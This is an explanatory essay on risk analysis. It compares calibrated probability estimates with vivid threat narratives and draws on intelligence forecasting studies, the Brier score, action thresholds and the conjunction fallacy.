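# How decision-makers weigh calibrated risk estimates against vivid threat narratives

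## The decision, the estimate and the threat narrative

People who have to decide about a danger usually get an estimate of how likely the harm is, perhaps as a percentage, and an account of how it would happen, including who would do it, with what, and to whom. Officials and organisations sometimes act on the account and disregard the estimate, even when the estimate comes from a source with a good record. Psychologists, intelligence scholars and risk analysts have studied why this happens and whether it is always a mistake.

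Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, tested readers with simulated intelligence reports. Suppose an official reads one of them and learns that a militant group has threatened the United States through a foreign newspaper. Four months ago an informant warned that the group had tried to buy explosives, but nobody knows whether it succeeded. The FBI has intercepted a phone call in which people with suspected links to the group repeatedly mentioned Washington, and has noticed what looks like surveillance of federal buildings there. The group has bombed government buildings abroad. In a short summary, the analysts write that the group might attack a federal building in Washington, that a plausible worst case is 1,000 deaths and injuries and $50 million in property damage, and that the probability of the attack over the next six months is 5%.

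The official cannot determine from the evidence whether 5% is high enough to justify paying for extra guards. Dieckmann also wrote a version in which the number was 20% and left the evidence unchanged, so an official who reads only the evidence cannot tell the two reports apart.

Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, write that decision-makers often meet this pairing of a number with a supporting narrative. In intelligence work the number is usually missing. Dieckmann reprints the President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001, headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Its authors mention activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, about 70 FBI investigations, and some sensational reports that they could not corroborate. They give no probability. (The attacks came five weeks later, which makes it hard now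 to read the document as its first readers did.)

Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%.

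### Risk, narrative and model

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? They write the answer as a list of triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. Removing p from each triplet leaves a list of pairs (s, x), which they call a hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. Paté-Cornell (2025) still characterises risk by computing both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios. In these terms, the evidence about the plotters and the worst case describe only a hazard until the last sentence adds the 5% needed to describe a risk.

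How much weight the 5% deserves depends on its source. A calibrated estimate comes from a source whose predicted probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. American rain forecasts are well calibrated, according to Issues in Science and Technology, while the foreign policy experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for many years were generally overconfident. One attack or one quiet half-year can't show whether 5% was right; that takes a record of many forecasts. Dieckmann's report includes no such record, so what follows assumes that the analysts have a good one.

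A threat narrative is a connected account of how a particular harm would come about, usually with no probability attached. A threat model also describes who or what could cause the harm, by what steps and against what target, but it keeps the steps separate so that someone can examine each one. To turn Dieckmann's evidence into a threat model, an analyst would list what the group has to do: obtain explosives, choose and study a building, get people and a device to it, and set the device off. The analyst would then put each piece of evidence next to the step it bears on. There are repeated sightings for the surveillance, an attempt with an unknown result for the explosives, and nothing for getting the device to the building. A reader of the narrative can easily miss that gap because the story makes sense without the missing evidence, but the model shows it as an empty line.

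An official would also use the list of steps to decide where to intervene. Guards at the door make the last steps harder but don't affect the purchase of explosives. Tighter controls on explosives make that purchase harder, whichever building the group has in mind. The 5% estimate doesn't include this information, and two plots with the same probability could call for quite different measures. But even a complete list of steps doesn't show whether the attack has a chance of one in twenty or one in two thousand.

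People tend to find a bare number disappointing. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, report that after 2001 people often asked Gregory Treverton, a risk analyst at the RAND Corporation, how to protect their families from terrorists. He replied that anyone's probability of dying in an attack was essentially zero, so they should do nothing. Treverton thought this answer hardly satisfying, but Mueller and Stewart cannot see why. They have a point, since "do nothing" is the right advice whenever the probability is too low for any available measure to be worth its price. Decision-makers need a threshold to judge when the probability is that low.

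### How high a probability is high enough

Suppose a measure costs C, the harm would cost L if it happened, and the measure prevents a fraction e of that loss. Let p be the probability of the harm over the period that C pays for. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the official pays C for certain and still expects to lose (1 − e)pL. The measure is the cheaper course when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL,

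which simplifies to C < epL, and so to

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth its cost. If the guards cost $2 million and prevent half of a $100 million loss, the threshold is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. This attack is much smaller than the worst case in Dieckmann's report, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Probability of attack | Expected loss without guards | Cost of guards plus remaining expected loss | Cheaper course |
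|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | No guards |
| 5% | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | Guards |
| 10% | $10.0 million | $7.0 million | Guards |

The probability estimate can therefore change the decision even when the plotters and the target stay the same. In expectation, the guards lose 1.5 million dollars at 1%, save half a million at 5%, and save 3 million at 10%. If the measure prevents the whole loss, e is 1 and the threshold simplifies to C/L, which weather forecasters know as the cost-loss ratio. Stephenson (2025) combines that ratio with the base rate (how often the event happens in the class of cases at hand) to derive the expected losses from repeated forecasts of severe events.

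The formula also requires a threat model. The estimate supplies p, but e depends on how the group would cause the harm and whether guards at the door would stop it. If the guards would prevent only 30% of the loss, the threshold rises to 6.7%, and they are no longer worth having when the probability is 5%. A mistaken threat model can therefore reverse a decision even when the probability is right.

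The period and the loss are both easy to get wrong. If the danger is steady, a 5% chance of an attack over six months is only about a 2.5% chance over three, which is below the 4% threshold for guards who cost 2 million dollars for three months. The loss, L, should be the average cost of an attack if one happened, but intelligence reports often supply a worst case. An official who enters 1 billion dollars where 100 million belongs gets a threshold of 0.4% and will buy the guards at a probability of 1%, which the formula will appear to justify. Mueller and Stewart accuse American homeland security officials of dwelling on worst cases in much this way.

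Kaplan and Garrick would object to multiplying probability by consequence, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can then come out equal, and in their view the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". They want the decision-maker to see the whole curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Their complaint about summing up a risk in one number is fair, and someone who especially dreads catastrophes may want to count them at more than their money value. That changes the threshold, but the decision-maker still has to compare p with it.

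### What it means to discount an estimate

Decision-makers discount an estimate if they would have made the same decision had the estimate been on the other side of their own action threshold, and they have stated no reason why the difference should not matter. For example, an official with a threshold of 4% who buys guards at an estimate of 5% has discounted the estimate if they would also have bought them at 0.1% and cannot say why. An official with the same threshold who buys guards at 10% and would also have bought them at 40% has not discounted the estimate, because both figures are above the threshold.

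An official who seems to be discounting an estimate may simply disagree with it, believing that the true figure is nearer 15% because the analysts underrate the informant. If the analysts had said 0.1%, this official would have lowered their own figure too, perhaps to 0.5%, and sent the guards home. However, the analysts in Dieckmann's report write that they based their figure on the evidence they have just listed. An official who reads about the informant and the phone call, feels alarmed, and moves from 5% to 20% has therefore counted the same evidence twice, unless there is reason to think the analysts weighed it badly.

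Giving severe losses extra weight is different, because the decision still depends on the estimate. Suppose the official counts the 100 million dollars as 300 million because the money represents lives. The threshold then falls to about 1.3%, so the official buys guards at 5% but still declines them at 1%.

A low action threshold is probably what people most often mistake for discounting. If a locked side door costs 50,000 dollars and also prevents half of the loss, the threshold is 0.1%, so locking the door makes sense whether the risk is 1%, 5% or 10%. The decision stays the same across that range for a reason anyone can check. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies how people search images for rare targets, described the general trade-off in the National Academies' *Social and Behavioral Sciences for National Security* (2017). Because threats and harmless things overlap in appearance, anyone who shifts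 the cut-off to miss fewer threats must accept more false alarms. Choosing the cut-off means judging which error is worse, and a person can do that while taking the probabilities seriously.

Avian flu shows how easily onlookers can assume a threat is likely when experts think it warrants preparation even at a low probability. In October 2005 researchers asked public health experts how likely the H5N1 virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most put the probability at around 10%, though a minority went higher. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that they had probably seen how worried the health experts were and inferred that the probability must be large. But a 10% chance was ample reason to prepare, because the survey also yielded an expected fatality rate of 15% among those infected.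 The extensive press coverage left out the probability, so readers could later take the officials for alarmists when no pandemic came.

The clause about stated reasons does not require the reason to be good. An official might say that the analysts' record comes from a different kind of threat, or that the plot has changed since they wrote their estimate. Reasons like these can justify an override, a decision that departs from what the estimate and an agreed rule recommend. Once the official states a reason, other people can dispute it, which is not possible with discounting in the sense used here because the official gives no reason.

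A single decision rarely shows what the same person would have done with a different risk estimate. Experimenters address this by giving different readers different probabilities alongside identical evidence, as Dieckmann did. Outside the laboratory, the best substitute is a written decision rule, because anyone can enter other estimates and see what the decision would have been.

### Errors in both directions

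Mueller and Stewart, drawing on an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, report that the Department of Homeland Security frequently scored a potential target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the department protected targets scoring at least 70 points. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences would be protected even if its likelihood score were zero. A target with 40 points would reach at most 60, and would stay unprotected even if an attack were certain. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target zero, although a likelihood score of zero need not mean that an attack is impossible. Under the additive rule, likelihood could change the decision only for targets near the cut-off, so the department paid for protection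 against negligible risks and left some substantial ones unfunded.

Mueller and Stewart think that the first error dominated American spending after 2001. They put the increase in domestic homeland security costs over the decade at more than a trillion dollars. In their version of the threshold question, the added measures would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year to pay for themselves, assuming each attack would otherwise have succeeded and done 100 million dollars of damage. They say they tilted the assumptions in favour of the spending. The result is an average over a very large programme, so some individual measures may well have passed the test, but it is hard to find a plausible p that would justify the total spending.

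The kind of story seems to matter, as well as whether there is one. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, told the National Academies' meeting about a study in which people read about deaths at a theme park in Southern California. The harm was the same across the versions compared, but readers judged the risk much higher when terrorists had caused it with a bomb or anthrax than when the cause was a propane explosion or an ordinary infectious disease. The events were hypothetical, and no budget depended on the ratings. If budgets do follow such ratings, propane explosions will get too little attention and anthrax attacks too much.

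Neglect of other risks is harder to document because there is no spending to add up. Mueller and Stewart list some of the losses from Hurricane Katrina among the costs of the terrorism effort, because they think the Department of Homeland Security might have reduced those losses had it been less preoccupied with terrorism. They leave the losses out of their total, and the claim is better read as a suspicion than as a finding.

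Decision-makers who rely on threat narratives are also likely to neglect scenarios that nobody has described, because a narrative cannot include them. Critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety complained that it could list only the accidents its analysts had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add one line for all the scenarios left out and give it a probability, taking into account that none of them has happened yet. An estimate built on base rates can include those scenarios because it counts harms however they came about. An official who pays only for protection against plots that someone has written down is treating the probability of all others as zero.

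## What makes a risk estimate calibrated

An official who hires guards because analysts put the chance of an attack at 5% is relying on the analysts' record. The official can check that record by comparing many of their past estimates with what happened.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Suppose 100 buildings receive threats and attackers strike 10 of them, so the base rate is 10%. One forecaster gives every building a 10% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which buildings to guard. Another forecaster divides the buildings into two groups of 50 and gives each building in one group a 2% chance and each building in the other an 18% chance. Attackers strike one building in the first group and nine in the second, so these forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. They also have some resolution, meaning that they help separate the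 buildings that attackers strike from the rest.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each case, take the probability p and subtract the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the difference and average over all n cases:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Under the flat forecasts, each of the 10 buildings that attackers struck contributes (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and each of the other 90 contributes 0.01, for an average of 0.09. The same calculation gives the sorting forecaster an average of about 0.084.

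A formula that Murphy published in 1973, and that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses to assess calibration, splits the score into parts:

Brier score = base-rate term − resolution + calibration error

The base-rate term is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for anyone who forecasts these buildings. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's actual rate and the overall rate. The actual rates in the sorting forecaster's two groups are each 8 percentage points from the overall 10%, so resolution is 0.08², or 0.0064. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the probability given to each group and that group's actual rate.

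Another forecaster, an alarmist, sorts the buildings just as well but gives the low group 10% and the high group 50%. The last column of the table assumes the guards from the earlier example, who cost $2 million per building and prevent half of a $100 million loss. They are worth hiring when the risk is above 4%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Guards plus losses, 100 buildings |
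|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | $700 million |
| Sorting | 2% and 18% | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.084 | $650 million |
| Alarmist | 10% and 50% | 0.0544 | 0.0064 | 0.138 | $700 million |

The sorting forecaster saves the official $50 million by identifying 50 buildings that don't need guards. The alarmist has the worst score, and an official who takes those numbers at face value guards every building. But an official who has seen the alarmist's record can adjust 10% to 2% and 50% to 18%, and save the same $50 million. The flat forecasts can't be corrected this way because they assign every building the same risk. If someone has kept a record of forecasts and outcomes, bias is therefore a smaller defect than a lack of resolution.

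Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier score by reporting probabilities higher or lower than they believe. If the true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is p² − 2pq + q, which is lowest when p equals q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that an error of ε in either direction raises the expected score by ε². For rare dangers this penalty is tiny. Forecasting 5% when the true probability is 1% adds only 0.0016, which would be hard to detect in most records, yet the error is enough to put the estimate above an official's 4% threshold.

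The score can rank forecasts in the wrong order for a particular decision. Hoessly compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true probability of 10%. The 0% forecast has the better expected score, 0.100 against 0.1125. But an official who buys when the probability exceeds 4% would much prefer the 25% forecast, because it leads to the right purchase.

Scores from different sets of cases are not comparable, because outcomes with probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to score well on. In Hoessly's simulations, osteoporosis predictions that were all 10 percentage points too high scored 0.064, better than the 0.168 for perfect predictions of smoking. So a low score by itself doesn't establish good calibration.

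### What one outcome can show, and what 300 can

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly, or judged well and been unlucky.

A single outcome is still weak evidence of whose estimates to trust. Suppose one analyst gave an attack a 5% chance and another gave it 20%. If the attack happens, an onlooker has some reason to favour the second analyst, who rated it four times as likely. If it doesn't, the onlooker learns almost nothing about which analyst to trust, because both expected no attack, one at 95% and the other at 80%. A single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

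When an event is rare, nearly every case passes without it, and each of those cases reveals little about the rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that n independent cases all pass without an event is 0.99 to the power n. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if it would have produced the observed result less than 5% of the time. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so it takes about 300 cases without an event to reject a rate of 1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*.

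An agency that assessed 10 comparable threats every six months would need 15 years to collect 300 cases, by which time many of the analysts would have left and the groups they watched would have changed. The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred buildings that a single group might attack are closer to one case than to 300. And the agency has to be able to detect attacks, because it would record an unnoticed intrusion into a computer network as a case in which nothing happened.

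The upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators' guidance applies the rule of three to some side effects found only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. After 300 cases without an event, an official can say that the rate is probably below 1%. But it could still be 0.5% or 0.01%, and those rates could call for different decisions.

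Underestimates of small risks can come to light much sooner than overestimates. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 separate threats a 1% chance each and two of them lead to attacks. If the forecasts were accurate, there was less than a 2% chance of that result. But if a forecaster gives each threat a 5% chance and none materialises, even 58 such forecasts are too few to reject the estimate at the usual 5% significance level. Forecasters who exaggerate small risks are therefore unlikely to be embarrassed for a long time.

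### The Canadian forecasts

Intelligence organisations rarely keep the records that such checks require. One exception was the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which produces strategic assessments for senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, its 15 analysts attached numbers to most of the forecasts in the internal versions of their reports, but the finished versions omitted them. The analysts chose from nine values on a scale from 0 to 10. In one forecast, they judged it very unlikely, or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

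In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) began with 3,881 judgements from these reports. They excluded explanations of past events, forecasts of the form "if X, then Y", forecasts without numbers, and forecasts too vaguely worded to check. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened in each case, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

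The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is a base-rate term of 0.240, minus resolution of 0.182, plus a calibration error of 0.016. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.240, and the analysts removed about three-quarters of that uncertainty. Mandel and Barnes put the comparable figure for the best political experts in Tetlock's long study at about 20%.

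Most of the remaining miscalibration was underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The bias was larger for harder questions and for questions that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials become cautious about overstating a case.

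Because the bias was consistent, a formula could correct much of it after the fact. Mandel and Barnes replaced each forecast f with

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

which pushes probabilities away from 50% whenever a is greater than 1. The best fit came at a = 2.2, where 75% becomes about 92% and 25% becomes about 8%. The typical gap between forecast and outcome, measured as the square root of the calibration error, shrank from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. It was 4.6 when they rounded each corrected forecast to the nearest value on the analysts' own scale. They chose the strength of the correction on the same forecasts they used to judge it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies against copying it before studying their own forecasts. They also point out that readers who already know a source is timid may correct for this in their heads, and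 would then correct twice.

Dropping the ambiguous forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes put them back with partial scores for partial outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, and when they treated forecasts with vague wording as 50%, it rose to 0.097. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and were able to code 2,013 of them. These used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The forecasts again showed very good calibration and resolution, along with underconfidence, and the good results did not seem to be due mainly to easy topics.

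The Canadian record is less informative about rare dangers. A base-rate term of 0.240 implies that the forecast events happened in about 40% or about 60% of cases, so most of the evidence concerns events far more likely than a 1% threat. The analysts' scale also had no value between 0 and 1 in 10. Nobody can tell from these forecasts whether the same analysts could have distinguished a 1% danger from a 5% one, the distinction the official with a 4% threshold needs.

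### Quick judgements by national security officials

Friedman studied a much broader group and found the opposite bias. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took an online survey at one of four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

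Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but like the alarmist forecaster, they lost the benefit of this resolution by giving numbers that were too extreme. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

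The officials also tended to believe whatever statement the survey gave them. Friedman wrote two mutually exclusive versions of each of 280 questions and gave each official one version at random. For example, some officials judged whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others judged whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. An official who asks only "how likely is this plot?" may therefore get a higher answer than one who also asks how likely it is that the plot comes to nothing.

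Friedman tested whether a short explanation could reduce officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty, and saw a graph of the results. They spent an average of two minutes on this. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see the explanation, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the officials who read the explanation still scored worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question. They also took the survey only once, straight after reading the explanation, so Friedman could not measure how long the effect lasts.

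The survey measured quick intuitions, as Friedman acknowledges, and officials put more effort into real decisions. But the bias also appeared when some of the officials answered in words instead of numbers. The statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

### Why one group was too cautious and the other too sure

The Canadian score of 0.074 and Friedman's 0.280 come from different questions, so they don't show that one group was nearly four times as good as the other. It is safer to compare each group with its own benchmark. The Canadians easily beat a flat forecast, while most of Friedman's officials did not.

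The two groups worked under different conditions. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialised in, chose which forecasts to make, consulted other experts, and defended their results to a manager, so Mandel and Barnes regard the forecasts as products of the organisation. Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, on subjects someone else had picked, and faced no consequences for errors. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, while the Canadian analysts became more underconfident. Writing in Policy Options about a similar contrast with Tetlock's experts, Mandel thought the studies differed in too many ways for any quick explanation to be reliable.

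The same people can be overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Across both tests, their 90% ranges contained the true figure only about 56% of the time, which is severe overconfidence. On the true-or-false statements they were underconfident, with confidence averaging 12 percentage points below their accuracy.

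The course made the analysts' ranges much better, but it also made them more underconfident about the true-or-false statements, where they were already too cautious. The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught people to be less confident without making them better at judging when confidence was warranted. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice would not easily explain the opposite effects on the two tasks. Friedman's two-minute explanation seems to have worked in much the same way, and it helped because nearly everyone who read it was overconfident.

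Training with repeated scoring may improve calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* covers thousands of people who forecast hundreds of events over three years. The forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. The organisers also used earlier research to structure the questions and the forecasters' discussions. Because they changed several things together, the result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

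Correcting a forecast for the wrong group's errors can lead an official to a harmful decision. Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%, and to adjust other people's advice in the same way. Under the formula that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian analysts, a forecast of 10% becomes about 0.8%. An official with a 4% threshold who receives a 10% forecast would hire the guards after Friedman's adjustment but not after the Canadian one. Friedman's advice probably suits survey statements that are about as likely to be true as false. Bombings have a base rate far below 40%, so applying his advice to them would justify guarding nearly everything.

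### What to ask of a source

An official who wants to know how far to trust a 5% estimate can start by asking for the source's record on similar questions, but most agencies cannot yet provide one. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* (Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) recommends that the intelligence community regularly measure the accuracy of its forecasts. Friedman notes that American agencies have traditionally resisted this, arguing that the figures could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Where a record exists, the official needs to see how many forecasts the source made at each level of probability and how often the events happened. A single average score could hide the fact that a source is excellent near 50% but has never had a forecast below 10% tested. For a new kind of danger, such as people using AI to cause harm, there may be no comparable record.

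The official can also ask what base rate the source started from. If the analysts reply that 2 of 40 comparable groups carried out an attack within six months of a threat, the official can see where the 5% comes from and question whether the groups are comparable. If they reply that none of 40 did, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7.5%, so the official can't tell from the history alone whether the risk is above or below 4%. An estimate far from the base rate can still be right, because resolution consists of separating unusual cases from ordinary ones, but the analysts should be able to name the evidence for the difference.

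Disagreement among analysts matters most when their estimates fall on both sides of the action threshold. If five analysts gave figures between 4.5% and 7%, the official can buy the guards without finding out who is right. If two gave 1% and three gave 8%, an official who saw only the average of about 5% would miss a dispute that would change the decision. It may be worth paying to learn what the two sides disagree about before buying the guards. Analysts can also agree closely and still be wrong, because those who share the same evidence and assumptions can share a mistake in their reasoning. All nineteen of Friedman's survey groups were overconfident.

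## Why a detailed threat story seems likely

An official who has checked the analysts' record may still feel, after reading Dieckmann's report on the militant group, that an attack is more likely than 5%. That feeling can be wrong even if all the evidence in the report is true. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it and how well its parts fit together, and neither is a reliable guide to how often such events happen.

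### Vividness and availability

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes a widely used definition of vividness by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. Information is vivid if it tends to hold attention and stir the imagination because it engages the emotions, is concrete and easy to picture, and feels close in time, space or sensory experience. The report on the militant group fits this definition for a reader who works in Washington, because it describes up to a thousand casualties, surveillance of federal buildings, and a possible attack in the reader's own city within six months. A base rate, such as 2 attacks by 40 comparable groups, has none of these qualities.

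Psychologists usually use the availability heuristic to explain how vividness could affect judged probability. People generally judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine an example, instead of by counting cases. This usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when examples come to mind easily for some other reason.

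Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated such a failure with seven-letter words. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has n as its sixth letter, so words with n in sixth place must be at least as common as words ending in "ing". But students given a minute to list examples produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and only 2.9 words with n in sixth place. Other students estimated how many of each they would find in four pages of a novel. Their median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with n in sixth place.

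People can't remember examples of a threat that has never materialised, so they have to imagine one, which is much easier after reading a threat narrative. The word experiment doesn't show that this raises the probability they assign, because it didn't involve anything frightening. Tversky and Kahneman's work on forecasts is more direct evidence.

### The conjunction fallacy

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%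 for the invasion and suspension together.

The second figure cannot be the larger one if both are right. Whenever an invasion and a suspension both happen, a suspension happens, so

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension).

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Students made this error when estimating the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average estimate was 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

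Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link between the two events misleads people. Suppose a forecaster gives the invasion a 1% chance, and a break in relations a 50% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is then 0.5%. But it is easier to judge what would follow an invasion than to judge the chance of both events, and the 50% answer raises the final estimate.

They tested the role of this link with a question about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58% of students chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. A motive had a similar effect in a question about a businessman under police investigation. Only 23% of students thought it likelier that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share rose to 50% when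 the statement included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, although he might have had many others.

The forecasters had little reason to take "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so there was no contrast to suggest that reading. People also make the error when the word "probability" does not appear. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they had chosen came up in 20 rolls of a die. Sixty-five percent bet on a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, even though the shorter one would win whenever the longer one did.

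A better defence is that the forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland gave a sensible figure for the chance of a suspension, while some of the others may have put it too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows that the two averages are inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. Some of the other results fit this defence. Adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of higher prices.

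A story can therefore alert an official to a danger that the analysts overlooked. But an official who accepts a 0.47% probability for a crisis that begins in Poland must assign at least 0.47% to a crisis that begins anywhere. Raising the story's probability without raising the total is an error however the experiment is interpreted.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary work. How often people make the error also depends on the wording. When students estimated what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. The share fell to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. These students could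 notice the inconsistency by comparing their answers, but an official who reads one detailed scenario has nothing to compare it with.

### Five likely steps

The effect of adding steps is easy to calculate. Suppose the militant group has to complete five steps, and has a 70% chance of completing each one if it has completed those before it.

| Step | What the group must do | Probability that it gets this far |
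|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtain explosives | 70% |
| 2 | Build a working device | 49% |
| 3 | Choose and study a building | 34% |
| 4 | Get people and the device there | 24% |
| 5 | Set the device off | 17% |

The joint probability of the five steps is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each step would need about a 93% chance for the whole plot to have a 70% chance. Yet the five-step account is more convincing than the bare statement that the group will bomb a building, because each step explains how the next becomes possible. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each more likely than not to succeed, and may not notice that the plot as a whole has an 83% chance of failing. Tversky and Kahneman warn that reasoning from scenarios favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

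Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If each step has a 60% chance of being completed, the joint probability is 8%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 50% it is about 3%, which is below the 4% threshold for hiring guards.

The words "if it has completed those before it" also matter. Suppose half of all such groups are competent and have a 95% chance at each step, while the other half have a 45% chance. The average chance at any step is 70%, but about 40% of the groups would complete all five steps. A group that has already built a working device is probably one of the competent ones, so its chance at each remaining step is above 70%. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets 17%, less than half the correct figure.

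The probability of an attack is also higher than the probability of any one plot. Suppose analysts give a detailed plot a 1% chance, and 20 other plots that nobody has written up have a 0.5% chance each. If the plots are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the threshold for posting guards is 4%, an official who considers only the detailed plot will decline them, even though the total is well above the threshold and the guards might be just as useful against the other plots. Someone who reasons from a single story can therefore overestimate the chance of that story while underestimating the chance of any attack.

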